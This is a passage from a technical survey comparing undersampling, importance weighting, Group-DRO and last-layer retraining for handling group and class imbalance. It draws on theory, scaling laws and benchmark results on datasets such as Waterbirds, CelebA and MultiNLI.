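With more than about 1,600 majority examples, a classifier has to memorise less if it relies on the spurious feature than if it relies on the core feature. The extra examples do harm because each one adds to the memorisation needed to use the core feature, even though they contain no misleading labels and give more information about that feature. Undersampling to 300 majority examples greatly reduces this memorisation. Importance weighting keeps all the examples, so it doesn't change the number to memorise.

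The theorem covers an extreme case, in which majority examples outnumber minority examples by at least 2,000 to 1 and the spurious feature is almost free of noise. With enough noise features, the worst-group error is at least two thirds, however the examples are weighted. Without any noise features, the classifier can't memorise, and weighting brings the worst-group error below a quarter in a similar problem with unlimited data. Simulations show the same pattern at a ratio of only 9 to 1, with a worst-group error of 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for the largest ones. When the groups were equal in size, the larger models did better than the small ones.

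Undersampling also worked well on the photographs. On CelebA, it left only 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on this subset had 15.1% worst-group error, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with weights, and their average errors were almost the same. Strong L2 regularisation also reduced the worst-group error of large weighted models, which then no longer fitted every training example.

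Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a real network may rely on a spurious feature for other reasons, such as the true rule being more complicated. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and in-distribution loss, so reducing that reliance can increase the loss.

### How extreme examples move the boundary

Extra majority data can raise worst-group error even without a spurious feature. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, point out that the extremes of a sample usually lie further from its mean when the sample is larger. The maximum-margin boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it, so the extreme examples of a larger class can push the boundary towards the smaller class.

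Standard learning theory can't show that discarding training examples improves a classifier. Its usual bound applies to the worst classifier that fits all the training data. Discarding examples lets more classifiers fit, so the bound can only get worse. Chaudhuri and colleagues instead study where the maximum-margin classifier's boundary lies.

In one dimension, suppose the majority class is centred at −μ and the minority class at μ, and the two have the same symmetric shape. The best boundary for the worst class is at 0. The maximum-margin boundary is halfway between the highest majority example and the lowest minority example. Let U(n) be the distance above the centre that a single example exceeds with probability 1/n, which is roughly how far the highest of n examples lies from the centre. The boundary is then at about

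½ · (U(n_maj) − U(n_min)),

which is on the minority's side of 0 if U(n_maj) is larger.

For example, suppose μ = 4, there are 100 minority examples, and each class follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The table ignores random variation in the extreme examples.

| Majority examples | U(n_maj) | Boundary | Errors per 100,000 minority inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (after undersampling) | 2.33 | 0 | 3 |
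| 1,000 | 3.09 | 0.38 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 3.72 | 0.70 | 48 |
| 100,000 | 4.26 | 0.97 | 122 |

Every tenfold increase in majority data raises the minority error. The errors are tiny because the theory requires separable training data, and larger samples stay separable only if the centres of the two bell curves are farther apart.

The theorem covers distributions of the Gumbel type, which include normal and exponential distributions. With high probability, the boundary learned from all the data is at least ½(1 − λ)(U(n_maj) − U(n_min)) from 0, and the boundary learned after undersampling is at most ½λ(U(n_maj) − U(n_min)) from 0. Here λ measures random variation in the extreme examples relative to the difference between U(n_maj) and U(n_min). If λ is small, undersampling gives a lower worst-class error. With 100 minority and 10,000 majority examples, λ is about 1 at a confidence level of 90%,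 so the theorem guarantees almost nothing at these sample sizes.

Distributions with a finite endpoint behave differently. Suppose majority inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and minority inputs between 0 and 1. The largest of 100 majority inputs is already close to 0, and adding more examples can't move it past 0. With 100 minority examples, the average worst-class error is about 0.5% whether we keep 10,000 majority examples or only 100. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove a weaker result for this type of distribution, that with at least a fixed positive probability, keeping all the data does no worse than undersampling.

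Their abstract calls the harmful case "heavy tails", but bell curves have light tails by the usual definition. The proofs compare distributions whose tails go on indefinitely with distributions that stop at an endpoint. They don't cover distributions that are heavy-tailed in the usual sense, such as the Pareto.

With a spurious correlation, the extreme examples tilt the boundary instead of shifting it. Chaudhuri and colleagues place four groups in two dimensions, with the label along one axis and the spurious attribute along the other. If the majority groups' extreme examples extend far enough beyond those of the minority groups, the boundary approaches the one learned without any minority examples. If this gap shrinks to zero as the samples grow, the boundary depends only on the label axis, and keeping all the data does no harm.

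In the paper's experiments, undersampling raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were almost as large when each image was reduced to four features, a setting closer to the theory. In plots of the features, the groups did not look evenly spread. These results are weak evidence that extreme examples caused the improvement, since many mechanisms could produce the same gain. The experiments also compared undersampling with unweighted training, so they don't show that undersampling beats weighting.

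### When weighting beats undersampling

Importance weighting can do better when the classifier cannot fit every training example. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study last-layer retraining, in which developers keep a network's learned features and fit a new linear classifier to them. They assume that each class follows a bell curve of the same width in every direction, with centres at distance s on either side of zero. The important quantity is

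δ = d/n,

the number of features divided by the total number of training examples. They let both numbers grow while δ stays fixed below 1, and they use the square loss, ½(z − 1)².

Let π be the minority's share of the examples. If δ is less than 2π, the weight that makes the two class errors equal is

w = ρ + (ρ − 1) · δ/(2π − δ).

Under the assumption that more weight on a class always lowers its own error and raises the other's, this weight also minimises the worst-class error. That error is

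Q(s² · √(1 − Δ)/√(Δ + s²)), where Δ = δ/(4π) + δ/(4(1 − π)),

and Q(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve exceeds x.

For example, with s = 2, δ = 0.2 and a 20% minority, the imbalance ratio is 4 and the best weight is 7. Δ is 0.3125, so the worst-class error is Q(1.597), or 5.5%. Undersampling reduces the training set to 40% of its size, which raises δ to 0.5. The classes are now equal in size, so Δ is also 0.5 and the error is Q(1.333), or 9.1%. The lowest possible error for these classes is 2.3%.

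The paper's equations also give the errors for other weights.

| Method | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|
| All the data, no weights | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| All the data, weight of 4 | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| All the data, weight of 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Undersampling | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Stromberg and colleagues say their weight strongly outperforms the usual one in this example, but the calculation shows only a slight improvement in the worst class. The usual weight of 4 also has a lower average error across the two classes. Either weight is much better than undersampling, which equalises the errors mainly by raising the majority error.

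The formula also shows how much the surplus majority examples are worth. Written in terms of the number of examples in each class, it is

Δ = (d/4) · (1/n_min + 1/n_maj).

As in the earlier calculations, unlimited majority data can at most halve Δ relative to undersampling. The next table uses 200 features and assumes the best weight wherever the classes are unequal.

| Majority examples | Minority examples | Δ | Worst-class error |
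|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (after undersampling) | 200 | 0.50 | 9.1% |
| 800 | 200 | 0.31 | 5.5% |
| Unlimited | 200 | 0.25 | 4.6% |
| 800 | 800 | 0.125 | 3.3% |

Keeping the 600 surplus majority examples clearly helps here, but adding 600 minority examples would help more than adding any number of majority examples.

The theory of Stromberg and colleagues differs from that of Chaudhuri and colleagues mainly in whether the classifier can fit the training data perfectly. Chaudhuri and colleagues assume that some boundary separates the training classes. Only the nearest examples determine the maximum-margin boundary, and importance weights can't move it. Stromberg and colleagues assume overlapping classes and more examples than features. Fitting the classifier then involves trading off errors on different examples, and the weights affect that trade-off. If there were enough features for least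 squares to match every label exactly, the loss would be zero whatever the weights, so they would not affect the fit.

Last-layer retraining can fall on either side of this line, depending on the features and the number of examples. In tests on CelebA and CIFAR-10, Stromberg and colleagues found that two or three combinations of features captured 99% of the variation, so they used that number as d. For a hair-type task with a 21% minority and a class ratio of 3.8, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3 with 20 retraining examples and 3.8 with 1,000. The larger weight reduced the worst-class error with 20 examples. With 1,000, neither the formula nor the class ratio gave the best weight. These tests only compared different weights, so the evidence that weighting beats undersampling comes from the theory and simulations.

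Averaging many balanced fits can make use of the surplus majority examples even when a single balanced fit cannot. Under-bagging trains many classifiers, each on all the minority examples and a different random sample of the majority, and averages their scores. Suppose that, in the one-dimensional example with bell curves, we average the boundaries instead of the scores. Each boundary is centred on 0 because each training set is balanced. If the majority class is very large, averaging removes the variation due to the majority's extreme examples but not the variation due to the minority's, so the variance of the boundary falls by half.

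In *A replica analysis of under-bagging*, Takahashi (2024) studies linear classifiers with many features, using a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. Under-bagging averages classifiers trained on different undersampled datasets. When the number of minority examples is fixed, adding majority examples improves this average but hardly changes the performance of a single undersampled classifier. Weighting all the data does almost as well as under-bagging if the weights are carefully chosen and combined with L2 regularisation. With the usual importance weights, the default in common software, performance falls quickly as the number of majority examples grows.

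## Experiments that vary how many examples each group supplies

Most of the theory above predicts that an extra minority example helps more than an extra majority example. Researchers can test this by training the same model repeatedly and changing only the number of examples from each group.

### Adding cats, dogs or both

Chatterji and colleagues tested the effect of adding examples from each group under label shift, using CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs. They started with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs and set aside a fifth of the images for validation, which left about 2,000 cats and 400 dogs for training. They then added only dogs, only cats, or five cats for every dog. The test set had 1,000 images of each animal.

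Chatterji and colleagues trained small networks with importance weighting and stopped training early, which should have helped the weights keep their effect. They tried the usual loss and the VS loss, which also adjusts a network's scores according to the size of each class, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

With both losses, adding only dogs raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Adding only cats raised it little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it. Adding both in proportion raised it by less than 2 points more than adding dogs alone. The trends were similar with two further losses, one emphasising the highest-loss examples and the other the highest-loss group.

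The earlier calculation for a single fixed classifier gives much the same pattern, with the variance of the estimated error proportional to 1/n_min + 1/n_maj. Only 2,500 more cats were available, so the proportional mixture could add at most 500 dogs.

| Images added | Cats in training | Dogs in training | 1/n_min + 1/n_maj, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 400 | 100% |
| 2,500 cats | 4,500 | 400 | 91% |
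| 500 dogs | 2,000 | 900 | 54% |
| 2,500 cats and 500 dogs | 4,500 | 900 | 44% |

The formula predicts a small benefit from extra cat images, and the networks gained even less. The formula can't explain why extra cat images were sometimes harmful. Chatterji and colleagues attribute this to added bias, which would mean the weights did not fully correct the imbalance.

This study is small, covering one pair of classes with a few thousand tiny images, and it didn't include a network trained on an undersampled set. It therefore supports the claim that the number of minority examples limits accuracy, but not the claim that undersampling does as well as weighting.

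### How much one group gains from another

Majority data may be more useful when both groups contain both classes. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, measured this with a scaling law that has separate terms for the size of the group and the size of the whole training set:

loss on group g ≈ σ² · n_g^(−p) + τ² · n^(−q) + δ.

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total from all groups. The other symbols are constants fitted separately for each group, and this τ is unrelated to overlap. If σ is zero, examples from all groups help equally, and if τ is zero, only the group's own examples help.

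Rolf and colleagues fitted the law to five datasets by training models on many subsets of each. One dataset, ISIC, consists of photographs of skin lesions, which the model must classify as benign or malignant. The groups are patients aged 55 and over and patients under 55, and the loss is one minus the AUC. Leaving out terms too small to matter, the fitted laws are

- under 55: 0.068 · n_g^(−0.13) + 0.37 · n^(−0.30);
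- 55 and over: 0.37 · n_g^(−0.20).

These formulas predict the following results.

| Training images | AUC for under-55s | AUC for 55 and over |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from each group | 0.934 | 0.907 |
| 1,000 more from under-55s | 0.941 | 0.907 |
| 1,000 more from 55 and over | 0.939 | 0.919 |

Images of older patients improve the classifier's performance on younger patients about two thirds as much as images of younger patients do, but images of younger patients don't improve its performance on older ones. If the fit is right, the next 1,000 images should come from older patients, even though the two groups are already equal in size.

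Results differed on the other datasets. In a task built from CIFAR-10, the model decides whether the subject of a picture moves by air or land, and the groups are animals and vehicles. Neither group gained from the other's images. In a census dataset where the task is to predict high incomes, the fit implies that, for both women and men, about nine tenths of the benefit of going from 1,000 to 2,000 examples of each sex comes from the larger total.

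Rolf and colleagues warn against reading too much into these constants, because a range of values can fit the same results. For older patients in the skin data, the estimate of τ is almost zero, but its reported standard deviation is about 19,000. The claim that older patients gain nothing is therefore much less certain than the table suggests.

The law also assumes that examples from other groups never reduce performance, but some did in ISIC. The full collection combines several studies. The largest, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 were benign. Removing them from the training set raised the AUC on the other studies' images from 0.890 to 0.905. The cause may be the same shortcut that Compton and colleagues found when they merged data from different hospitals.

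Rolf and colleagues also tested whether the law can guide data collection. They took a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books from the website Goodreads. The task was to predict the reviewer's rating. They fitted the law to this sample and chose the mix of genres with the lowest predicted loss on the worse genre. They then drew new training sets one to eight times the size of the pilot sample. On average, the chosen mix had a lower worst-group loss than an equal split or the natural mix of genres, and its overall loss was no higher.

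The recommendations were unstable, however. Over ten repetitions, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 4% for a new set of 5,000 reviews, and from almost zero to 82% for a set of 40,000. A pilot sample may be a reasonable guide to a collection of about the same size, but it was of little use for planning one eight times as large.

### Groups that look alike to the network

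Fitting a scaling law requires many training runs. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a measurable property of a single trained network that would predict whether a group's share of the data matters. They trained a base model on a random part of a dataset, then retrained its last layer on 11 sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

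They measured sensitivity as the slope of a group's accuracy against its share of the training data. The total number of examples is fixed, so each example added from one group replaces one from the other. A slope of zero therefore means that the other group's examples are just as useful for that accuracy, not that the group's own examples are useless.

Accuracy on a group depended on that group's share of the retraining set much more in some tasks than in others. A model that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays was equally accurate on older patients whether the retraining set contained no older patients or only older patients. A model for skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the retraining set contained none from that source.

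Three common explanations did not consistently predict these differences: how rare the group was in the base model's training data, how poorly the base model performed on it, and how unequal its classes were. For example, X-ray patients with support devices made up less than 20% of the base model's data, but the model did no better on them when their share of the data rose.

Alloula and colleagues propose instead that a group's share matters more when the network's features separate it more clearly from the other group. They measure separation by the total variation distance between the two groups. This distance is one minus the overlap defined earlier, but they compute it from the network's features and compare only examples with the same label.

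They prove part of this hypothesis. Suppose two classifiers use the same features but learned from different mixes of the groups. If the separation is at most ε in each class, their accuracies on either group differ by at most

2ε + the difference in their overall accuracies.

With a separation of 0.02 and overall accuracies one point apart, the difference within a group is at most 5 points.

The bound can fail when one class is much more common in one group than in the other. Suppose almost everyone in group A is sick and almost everyone in group B is healthy. However similar the groups' features are, a classifier that always predicts "sick" would do well on group A and badly on group B, and one that always predicts "healthy" would do the reverse, though both could have the same overall accuracy. The experiments mostly use balanced accuracy, which avoids this problem by giving each class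 equal weight.

A small separation guarantees low sensitivity, but a large one doesn't guarantee high sensitivity, so the rest of the hypothesis depends on experiments. In the clearest one, Alloula and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained a network to tell even digits from odd ones. The separation between low and high digits was 0.17, about twice that between colours. Accuracy on both low and high digits fell sharply as each group's share of the retraining set fell, but the share of each colour hardly affected accuracy. The colour groups and the digit groups had the same class balance, base accuracy and frequency, so none of the three rival explanations would have predicted this difference.

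On the real datasets, separation and sensitivity were significantly correlated. When Alloula and colleagues trained the whole network instead of just its last layer, the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. To test whether separation causes the sensitivity, they also trained a network with a penalty on separation. The penalty reduced separation by about 13%, and the slope fell from 0.01 to 0.00, a change so small that it is only weak evidence of a causal link.

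The hypothesis could help developers decide which attribute to balance. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, and few datasets could supply enough examples of all of them. Alloula and colleagues measured separation in two large radiology models and found it greatest for the type of imaging procedure and the angle of view. Balancing the data on those attributes raised average group accuracy by 2 to 3 points, while balancing on gender or race had little effect. However, estimates of separation tend to be too high for small groups, and one group in the skin data had only 60 examples.

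The method also doesn't apply to label shift. In the cat and dog experiment, the groups are the classes, so no class contains two groups to compare.

### Choosing which group to collect next

In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how a developer who knows that group shares matter should decide what data to collect. They use four groups, defined by the label and one other attribute, as in Waterbirds.

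Their mathematical model has one set of features for the label and another for the attribute. Each set follows a bell curve centred on one side of zero or the other, depending on the value of the label or attribute. A set's separability, m, is the squared distance, in standard deviations, from zero to either centre. For any mix of the four groups, they find the linear classifier that is most accurate on that mix and calculate its accuracy on a test set with equal groups.

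With m = 2 for both sets of features, equal training shares give 92.1% accuracy. Pan and colleagues repeated the calculation for almost 118,000 other allocations, and a tenth of them reached at least 91.8%. Many unequal allocations are therefore almost as good as the equal one.

Some are exactly as good. The following shares are an invented example.

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
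| Waterbirds | 45% | 5% |
| Landbirds | 45% | 5% |

The largest groups are nine times the size of the smallest, but the background is unrelated to the type of bird. The best classifier for this mix therefore ignores the background, as it would if the groups were equal in size. No allocation can do better than equal shares in this model, because equal shares make the training and test distributions the same.

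The model depends only on each group's share of the data and treats the data as unlimited. It includes the bias from a skewed mix but leaves out the random error from having few examples. With 1,000 images, the mix in the table has only 50 waterbirds on land. The lower bound of Chatterji and colleagues comes entirely from that kind of random error, so the two results don't conflict.

Pan and colleagues turn the model into a rule for changing a dataset:

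1. Train a network on the current data and measure its accuracy on each of the four groups.
2. Use these accuracies to estimate the two separabilities.
3. Calculate how the accuracy on equal groups would respond to a small change in the class proportions or in the mix of attributes within each class.
4. Change the group shares in the direction that raises this accuracy fastest, then repeat from step 3.

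They compared this gradient rule with moving the same number of steps towards equal shares. The datasets included a synthetic version of Waterbirds and a sample of CivilComments. The task in CivilComments is to recognise toxic online comments, and the attribute is whether a comment mentions an identity group. The table gives worst-group accuracy after 15 steps, averaged over three runs.

| Starting allocation | Waterbirds, gradient rule | Waterbirds, towards equal shares | CivilComments, gradient rule | CivilComments, towards equal shares |
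|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 84.2% | 79.7% | 59.7% | 54.5% |
| Example 2 | 73.2% | 65.8% | 32.3% | 30.1% |
| Example 3 | 90.5% | 88.4% | 61.6% | 51.4% |

The gradient rule also did best in all six comparisons on two other image datasets. For the first Waterbirds example, Pan and colleagues also tried a version of the scaling-law approach. It reached 79.4% and required five extra training runs for each choice of direction.

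These results probably overstate the typical advantage, because Pan and colleagues picked starting allocations where their theory predicted a large difference. Average accuracy across the groups was also higher with the gradient rule, but at step 15 the difference was statistically significant in only 7 of the 12 comparisons. By step 25, the last step, several methods had reached similar accuracy. The gradient rule seems to reach a good allocation sooner, which is valuable when labels are expensive, but these results don't show that equal shares are a bad final allocation.

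The second Waterbirds example illustrates the purpose of the rule. The table gives the number of images in each group before and after undersampling to two different targets.

| | Class 1, background A | Class 1, background B | Class 2, background A | Class 2, background B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 1,124 | 28 | 6,404 | 1,444 | 9,000 |
| Undersampled to equal groups | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 112 |
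| Undersampled to the gradient target | 190 | 28 | 209 | 27 | 454 |

In the gradient version, the classes are nearly equal in size, and background A appears in 87% of one class and 89% of the other. This almost removes the link between class and background, as in the invented example, while keeping four times as many images as making all the groups equal in size would. Compton and colleagues balanced their merged hospital data in much the same way.

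For undersampling to equal groups, Pan and colleagues report an average group accuracy of 77.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 83.7%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it. The oversampling results are at least possible. Repeating images until every group had 6,404 gave 36.6% worst-group accuracy, slightly below the 37.6% for the original data. The gradient target, which expanded the smallest group from 28 images to only 857, gave 54.1%.

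Pan and colleagues also trained networks on 343 allocations of each dataset. On Waterbirds, equal shares gave 95.3% average group accuracy, while the best tenth of the allocations gave 95.9% to 96.6%. Choosing the best of 343 single runs favours runs that did well by luck. When they repeated some of the best allocations with three seeds, the averages ranged from 95.4% to 96.5%. Some unequal allocations are about as good as equal shares, and a few may be up to a percentage point better.

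### Equal group sizes as a target

Equal group sizes are the best target only under particular conditions. If every group has the same exponent p, the scaling law of Rolf and colleagues implies that the best share for a group is proportional to

(γ · σ²)^(1/(p + 1)),

where γ is the group's share of the test data. For two groups, equal shares are best if the test data are balanced and σ is the same for both. With p = 0.5, roughly the value for animals and vehicles, a group whose σ² is four times as large should supply 72% of a training set meant for balanced test data. A group that makes up 10% of the test data should supply 19% of the training set if σ is equal. This is nearly twice its share of the test data, but still far from half.

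Getting each group's share exactly right matters much less than avoiding very small groups. The next table uses p = 0.5, equal σ, balanced test data and a fixed total number of examples.

| Share of the smaller group | Part of the loss that depends on group sizes, relative to equal shares |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 30% | 1.07 |
| 20% | 1.19 |
| 10% | 1.49 |
| 5% | 1.94 |

Raising the smaller group from 10% to 20% helps more than raising it from 20% to 50%. Rolf and colleagues found a similar pattern. Overall loss changed little across the middle range of allocations, but it rose sharply when animals supplied less than 10% or more than 80% of the images in the CIFAR-10 task, and when older patients supplied less than 20% of the skin images. Importance weighting and similar methods also helped most when one group was very small.

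Equal group sizes are therefore a sensible default for someone with a fixed budget who expects balanced test data and knows little else about the groups. If minority examples are expensive, making nearly equal groups exactly equal may not be worth the money. If the network's features hardly separate the groups, the money may be better spent on more or better examples from any group.

The case for equal group sizes is weaker when achieving them requires discarding data. The table compares training sets of the same size, but undersampling makes the set smaller. Under the same assumptions, undersampling from 900 majority and 100 minority examples to 100 of each raises the part of the loss that depends on group sizes by 50%. The scaling law leaves out any bias towards the majority that comes from training on unequal groups, so undersampling is worthwhile only if it removes enough of that bias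 to make up for the lost examples.

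## Benchmark tests of undersampling against methods that keep all the data

Whether undersampling removes enough bias to make up for the lost examples depends on the dataset. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested undersampling on CelebA, Waterbirds, CivilComments and MultiNLI against methods that use every training example. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Words such as "no" and "never" are the misleading feature, because they appear mostly in contradictions.

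Undersampling to equal groups discards most of each dataset.

| Dataset | Groups | Training examples | Smallest group | Left after undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 4 | 162,770 | 1,387 | 5,548 (3.4%) |
| Waterbirds | 4 | 4,795 | 56 | 224 (4.7%) |
| CivilComments | 4 | 269,038 | 12,731 | 50,924 (18.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 6 | 206,175 | 1,521 | 9,126 (4.4%) |

### The competing methods

The baseline was standard training with no balancing. For importance weighting, Idrissi and colleagues drew examples from small groups more often, so each batch contained roughly equal numbers from every group. On average, this has the same effect as giving those examples more weight in the loss.

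Group-DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) trains a classifier to minimise the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues introduced it in the same paper as Waterbirds. During training it keeps moving weight towards the groups with the highest current loss, so the weights depend on each group's difficulty as well as its size.

Just Train Twice needs no group labels for the training data. It trains a first model briefly, on the assumption that this model's mistakes will mostly be examples where the spurious feature predicts the wrong label. It then trains a second model on a dataset that repeats the examples the first model misclassified, between 4 and 100 times in these experiments.

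Idrissi and colleagues used a pre-trained ResNet-50 for images and a pre-trained BERT for text. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, such as learning rate and regularisation strength, and ran each combination five times. They kept the settings and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, so every method, including standard training and Just Train Twice, benefited somewhat from group labels.

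### Undersampling and its best competitor

Chatterji and colleagues compare undersampling with the best competing method on each of these datasets, and add two label-shift tests from another paper. The first four rows give worst-group accuracy, and the last two give accuracy on balanced test data.

| Dataset | Best competitor | Its accuracy | Undersampling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Group-DRO | 86.9% | 85.6% | −1.3 |
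| Waterbirds | Importance weighting | 87.6% | 89.1% | +1.5 |
| CivilComments | Importance weighting | 72.0% | 71.8% | −0.2 |
| MultiNLI | Group-DRO | 78.0% | 68.9% | −9.1 |
| Imbalanced CIFAR-10 | LDAM-DRW | 87.81% | 84.59% | −3.2 |
| Imbalanced CIFAR-100 | LDAM-DRW | 59.46% | 53.08% | −6.4 |

On CelebA, undersampling came within 1.3 points of the best method after discarding almost 97% of the data. The differences on the first three datasets are too small to rank the methods. On CelebA, for example, the standard deviation between runs was 2.3 points for undersampling and 1.1 for Group-DRO. (Chatterji and colleagues label these figures as 95% confidence intervals, but Idrissi and colleagues report them as standard deviations.)

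MultiNLI's three classes are almost equal in size, so undersampling the classes, rather than the groups, removes only 309 of the 206,175 pairs. This should make practically no difference, but worst-group accuracy was 64.9% with class undersampling and 67.6% with standard training. A gap of two or three points between methods may therefore come from tuning and chance.

Undersampling averaged 82.2% across CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments, while Group-DRO and importance weighting both averaged 81.3%. These results support the claim that undersampling is competitive on such datasets, but not that it is better.

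### What could explain the losses

The loss on MultiNLI is too large to be noise. Idrissi and colleagues point out that the misleading words appear in only about 7% of the sentence pairs, so a classifier has to learn other features anyway. They suggest that removing this mild spurious correlation by fully balancing the groups isn't worth discarding so much data.

That can't be the whole explanation, because importance weighting keeps all the pairs and did hardly better, at 69.6%. Idrissi and colleagues argue that weighting resembles undersampling when training stops early, because the model has then seen only some of the majority examples. But the best weighted model for MultiNLI stopped after two passes, and by their formula it would have seen almost two thirds of the largest group by then, while undersampling keeps about 2% of it. They also estimate that the best weighted model for CelebA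 saw only 44% of the majority examples in three passes, but the formula gives that figure for one pass and about 83% for three.

Group-DRO may have done better because it gives more weight to groups that are harder to learn, and some of MultiNLI's six groups may be harder than others. The scaling law of Rolf and colleagues implies that equal groups are the best target only under particular conditions. Undersampling and ordinary importance weighting both treat the groups equally, which would explain their similar scores.

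The CIFAR results don't test undersampling. Chatterji and colleagues took them from *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2019), which reduced half the classes in each dataset to a tenth of their usual size. The row Chatterji and colleagues call "undersampled" comes from a method that draws images from rare classes more often and discards none. Cao and colleagues note that such resampling often overfits the minority examples. On CIFAR-100, the method did worse than standard training, which reached 54.6% accuracy.

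Actual undersampling might have done even worse, because it would have left only 5,000 of the 27,500 images in each dataset, or 50 per class on CIFAR-100. The two rows therefore provide no direct evidence for or against undersampling.

The best-performing method, LDAM-DRW, uses a larger margin for rarer classes. The margin is proportional to 1/n^(1/4) for a class with n examples, so a class with a tenth as many examples as another has a margin about 1.8 times as large. The method also trains without importance weights at first and applies them only near the end. *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Maximum Margin Loss* (2022) later reported slightly higher scores for a variant, 88.67% on CIFAR-10 and 59.93% on CIFAR-100.

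The delay helps even without the new margins. With the usual loss, introducing weights late in training raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 54.6% to 57.2%, and introducing resampling late raised it to 56.8%. Cao and colleagues also used balanced data to fit linear classifiers to the features of networks from the early stage of training. Features from standard training worked better than those from weighted or resampled training. This suggests using all the data to learn the features and balancing only afterwards.

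### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separate the two stages completely by training a network on all the data without balancing, then refitting only its last layer on a small dataset with equal groups. They create that dataset by undersampling held-out validation data and fit the new layer with logistic regression. They repeat this with ten balanced subsets and average the weights.

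The method works only if standard training produces useful features. To test whether it does, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey.

| Birds on their usual background in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
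| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

A network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background could still recognise the birds almost as well as one trained on balanced data. It did badly on ordinary test images because its last layer relied too much on the background, and replacing that layer can correct the problem.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy, followed by average accuracy in brackets. The averages weight each group by its share of the training data.

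| Dataset | Standard training | Group-DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) | 92.9% (94.2%) |
| CelebA | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |
| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |

Last-layer retraining scored 3.8 points higher than Idrissi and colleagues' undersampling on Waterbirds, 2.7 points higher on CelebA and 5.8 points higher on MultiNLI. The CivilComments scores aren't comparable because they use different groups. Some of the improvement may come from extra data, since Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the last layer to validation examples that Idrissi and colleagues used only for tuning.

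### Why the lower bound allows this

Features learned from majority examples would not help in the hard problems that Chatterji and colleagues use to prove their lower bound. In those problems, only minority examples provide information about the minority density, which must be estimated separately in each bin.

Photographs of birds have more structure. A waterbird's bill and feet look much the same over land as over water, so a network can learn to detect these features from the 1,057 waterbirds on water. The few images of waterbirds on land then only have to help set the weights in the last layer. The number of these weights is fixed, whereas the number of bins has to grow as the required accuracy rises.

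Chatterji and colleagues say a method must use additional structure of this kind to beat undersampling. The proof assumes only that the densities change gradually, which doesn't guarantee that features learned from one group will be useful for another.

Shared features may also explain why undersampling does so well on these benchmarks. A set of 224 bird photographs would probably be far too small to train a ResNet-50 from scratch, but the network had already learned from more than a million ImageNet photographs. Undersampling removed none of that pretraining data, even when it discarded 97% of CelebA.

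Last-layer retraining fails when the network hasn't learned the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When each digit always appeared with the same vehicle in training, they could not reliably recover the vehicle from the network's features, but they could when 1% of the images broke this pattern.

Useful information can also disappear before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, retrain a classifier on selected features from every layer and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

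Some biases may be too strong to remove by retraining only the last layer. On images whose shape and texture suggest different objects, an ImageNet network chose the object that matched the shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining its last layer on images with their natural texture removed. Training the whole network on those images gives 81.4%.

Undersampling may not be the best way to fit the last layer either. In the theory of Stromberg and colleagues, importance weighting works better when there are more examples than features.

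### Balancing classes instead of groups

Many datasets have class labels but no group labels, so balancing the classes is an easy substitute for balancing the groups. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, compared undersampling the larger class with two methods that keep all the data: sampling the smaller class more often and giving it more weight in the loss. They fine-tuned pre-trained networks until the training loss was close to zero, without early stopping.

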